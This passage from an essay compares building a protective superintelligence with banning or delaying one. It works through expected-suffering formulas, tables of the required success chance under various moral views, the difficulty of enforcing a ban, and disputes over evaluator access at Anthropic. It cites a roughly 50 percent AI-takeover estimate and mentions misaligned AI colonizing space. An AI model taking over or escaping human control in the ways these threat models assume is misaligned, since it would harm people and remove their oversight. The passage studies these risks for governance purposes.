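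The larger part of *F* may be the chance that a ban fails and someone less careful builds a superintelligence anyway. Call that chance *q*, and let *p*′ be this careless builder's chance of producing a working protector. If *E* is the suffering on Earth under a ban that holds, then

*F* = (1 − *q*) × *E* + *q* × (1 − *p*′) × *B*.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the main method for training chatbots on human feedback, puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50 percent if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He gives this estimate in lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). That leaves about a 50 percent chance of avoiding a takeover, which is a rough and generous value for *p*′ because avoiding a takeover is not enough to produce a protector. The table uses *p*′ = 50 percent and *E* = 1.

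| Chance that the ban fails (*q*) | *p* required if *B* = 10 | *p* required if *B* = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 89.6% | 99.4% |
| 10% | 86% | 94.9% |
| 50% | 70% | 75% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

If *B* is very large, *E* hardly matters. Building carefully is then better if the careful builder's chance of failing is lower than the ban's chance of failing multiplied by the careless builder's. If the ban has a 10 percent chance of failing, the careful builder's chance of failing would need to be below 5 percent.

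This is the reply's best argument, but it is easy to abuse because every developer can claim to be more careful than the others. If several do, they race, and the race makes all of them less careful. The argument also assumes that *q* is fixed, but a leading developer might lower it by supporting a ban.

There are other builders. In *AI #177 Part 2*, thezvi reports that in July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored within three points of Anthropic's Fable on a widely used index of model ability, though he suspects the score overstated what the model could do. A ban in the United States alone would therefore leave *q* high.

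### A permanent ban is also a lock-in

A ban on building superintelligence would have to be enforced permanently. To last a million years with 99 percent confidence, it would need the same yearly failure rate as a permanent protection, about 1 in 100 million. Supporters of a ban who object that a locked-in protection would bind all future generations face the same objection, because a permanent ban would also bind those generations.

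Gloor similarly argues that if a small, happy civilization stays on Earth, keeping competition and value drift under control for millions of years may take technology advanced enough to expand across the galaxy.

This is a problem for a ban, because the best design anyone has proposed for a lasting institution depends on loyal AI systems of roughly human ability. If the ban allows such systems, there will be many AIs that could do the research needed to build a superintelligence. If it forbids them, people will have to enforce it through the kinds of institutions that have lasted decades, or at best a few centuries.

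In the near term, a ban would probably be easier to enforce than a protection. Inspectors could look for large data centers, advanced chips and the power plants that supply them, all of which are hard to hide. They wouldn't need a theory of consciousness, and they wouldn't have to examine what every small computer was running or trust a superintelligence to do the inspecting.

The advantage shrinks over time because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computing power. If the computing power required halved every year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need only one in 17 years. Inspectors would then have to monitor small computers, or governments would have to restrict research and suppress ideas that were already public.

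A ban also leaves less room for error. A protection that misses one cruel simulation fails the victims in it but can still protect everyone else, whereas one violation of a ban on superintelligence might end the ban everywhere. If people ever settled other stars, a settlement could build a superintelligence long before anyone on Earth knew about it, so a permanent ban would require either banning settlement or putting an enforcer on every ship.

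A ban on superintelligence is easier to start than a protective superintelligence, but harder to sustain. The protector would be extremely hard to get right at the start, but once in place it might last for as long as anyone wanted.

### How the answer depends on moral views

So far only suffering has counted. Now suppose happiness counts too, and that a protected future contains a million units of happiness and no suffering, a failure contains 1,000 units of suffering and no happiness, and never building superintelligence leaves one unit of suffering and two of happiness. The chance of success needed to justify building then varies enormously with how much weight happiness gets relative to suffering.

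| Moral view | *p* required |
| --- | --- |
| Only the most intense suffering is beyond outweighing, which is all of *B* but a tenth of *F* | 99.99% |
| No amount of happiness outweighs any suffering | 99.9% |
| One unit of suffering outweighs 1,000 of happiness | 50% |
| One unit of suffering outweighs 100 of happiness | 9% |
| Happiness and suffering count equally (classical utilitarianism) | 0.1% |

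The table understates the difference between the first two rows because it assumes that success leaves no suffering at all. On a strict view, every headache counts and no amount of happiness makes up for it. A protected galaxy of ordinary human lives would almost certainly contain more suffering than Earth, so on this view building it would be wrong at any *p*. Someone with this view could accept only a protector that kept civilization small or abolished suffering entirely.

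On a threshold view, happiness can outweigh the headaches but not torture. Someone who holds this view wants a narrow ban on extreme suffering, and a successful ban could bring the relevant part of *G* close to zero. But the mild suffering in *F* no longer counts in favor of building, so *p* must be even higher. For this person the reply is coherent, and whether it succeeds depends on how reliable the protection is.

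A classical utilitarian would welcome a guarantee against suffering but doesn't need one to favor building superintelligence. Carl Shulman has argued that even a slight bias toward benevolence could make happiness predominate in the future. Suppose people devote 1 percent of all resources to producing happiness as efficiently as possible, and a few sadists devote 0.01 percent to producing suffering. If equal amounts of each take the same resources to produce, there will be 100 times as much happiness as suffering. Gloor gives a similar reason to think extremely good futures are much more likely than extremely bad ones: people would be aiming for the good ones, while the very worst outcomes require things to go wrong in very specific ways.

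The argument is weaker if suffering takes fewer resources to produce than happiness, or if threats lead compassionate people to hand their resources to cruel ones. It also fails on a strict view, because the 0.01 percent would still be an astronomical amount of suffering and the happiness elsewhere wouldn't make up for it.

Gloor calls a view "downside-focused" if, given how the world is, it mainly recommends making bad outcomes less likely. As a very rough guess, Gloor puts the dividing line at views on which extreme suffering counts about 100 times as much as extreme happiness, or perhaps 1,000 times. Gloor argues that people with downside-focused views should put little effort into preventing human extinction in general, because survival makes space colonization more likely, and most of the possible suffering is in futures where space is colonized. They should usually support research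 on AI alignment, since a misaligned AI would probably colonize space as well. This advice is about where to put extra effort when somebody is likely to build superintelligence anyway, so it doesn't imply that building it is better than a ban that holds.

A closely related debate is over whether human survival is good on balance. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) argue that it is in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. As DiGiovanni summarizes their case, humanity's descendants will probably have values close to the ones people would hold after reflection, and the technology to act on them. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also offer two reasons meant for people who focus on suffering: if humans don't colonize space, others might do so with worse results, and humanity's descendants might relieve suffering that already exists in the cosmos.

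DiGiovanni disputes both the ethics and the forecast. Adding up happiness and subtracting suffering leads to the Very Repugnant Conclusion, that a world where everyone flourishes and nobody suffers is worse than one where even more people live in unrelieved torment, provided that the second world also contains enough people whose lives are barely worth living. DiGiovanni finds this very hard to accept, and concludes that views on which some suffering can't be outweighed deserve serious weight. DiGiovanni also expects humanity's descendants to cause a great deal of extreme suffering in pursuit of their own goals, and thinks it too unlikely that they would relieve more than they cause. Pilz, Bergman and colleagues likewise argue that reducing extinction risk could do more harm than good in expectation.

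This debate compares survival with extinction, but forgoing superintelligence is neither extinction nor expansion into space. Someone could consistently want humanity to survive and never build a superintelligence. (DiGiovanni strongly opposes trying to make extinction more likely, partly because cooperating with people who have other values works better.) But the two reasons that Brauner and Grosse-Holz offer suffering-focused readers both assume a civilization that can act across space, and humanity might well be unable to do that if it permanently gave up superintelligence. Reliable protection would also remove DiGiovanni's main worry about what a spacefaring civilization would do, so the disagreement with Brauner and Grosse-Holz becomes largely one about *p*.

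### Waiting until the protection can be verified

People could forbid building superintelligence until someone can show that a protection would work, so they don't have to choose today between building it and never building it.

Suppose *B* is 1,000 and *p* would be 90 percent if people built a protector now. Expected suffering would be 100. If they waited until *p* reached 99.9 percent, it would be 1, unless a careless builder with *p*′ = 50 percent got there first, in which case it would be 500. Waiting is better as long as the chance of being overtaken is below about 20 percent. At 1 percent a year, people could afford to wait about 22 years, and at 5 percent a year only about four. (This ignores the suffering on Earth in the meantime, which is tiny on this scale but includes everything that happens in factory farms during those years.)

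Waiting is better on nearly every view in the table. A classical utilitarian who needs *p* to be only 0.1 percent would still prefer 99 percent to 90. The reachable universe shrinks so slowly that one extra percentage point of *p* would justify even a million-year wait. But people who give special weight to those alive now have a reason to hurry, since those now alive might die of diseases that a superintelligence could cure.

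For now, developers would have to do the same thing whether they were waiting to build superintelligence or had agreed never to build it. An objector and a patient defender of the reply could therefore sign the same treaty and disagree only about what should end it. The defender would end it once the evidence was good enough, while the objector would expect the standard of evidence to slip.

That worry is reasonable, because the people who judge the evidence may gain from a favorable verdict. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. If a developer and an outside evaluator can disagree about whether a model has reached a threshold,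 they could also disagree about whether a protector is ready.

Outsiders may not be able to settle such disputes. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators far more access than before, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Its reason was that this evidence could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, but it would apply even more strongly to evidence about a working superintelligence. A permanent decision on behalf of everyone would then rest on documents that almost nobody could read. A treaty could require independent evaluators from several countries to see all the evidence and agree before anyone built a protector.

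Some people in the industry already want to slow down. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. But they also report METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its own models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. Christiano thinks the world should probably slow down now, so that it has the security and governance to stop later, when stopping matters most. These proposals and steps fall short of waiting for a verified protection, but if the world can't slow down for a year, it won't be able to enforce a wait of decades or a permanent ban.

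Waiting also requires allowing the research that would end the wait. If governments forbade all work on advanced AI, *p* would stay roughly where it is, and waiting would become forgoing superintelligence by default. If they allowed work on alignment, some of it would also make AI more capable, and a careless builder could use the results. In the example above, if research raised the yearly chance of being overtaken from 1 percent to 5 percent, it would have to succeed in about four years instead of 22.
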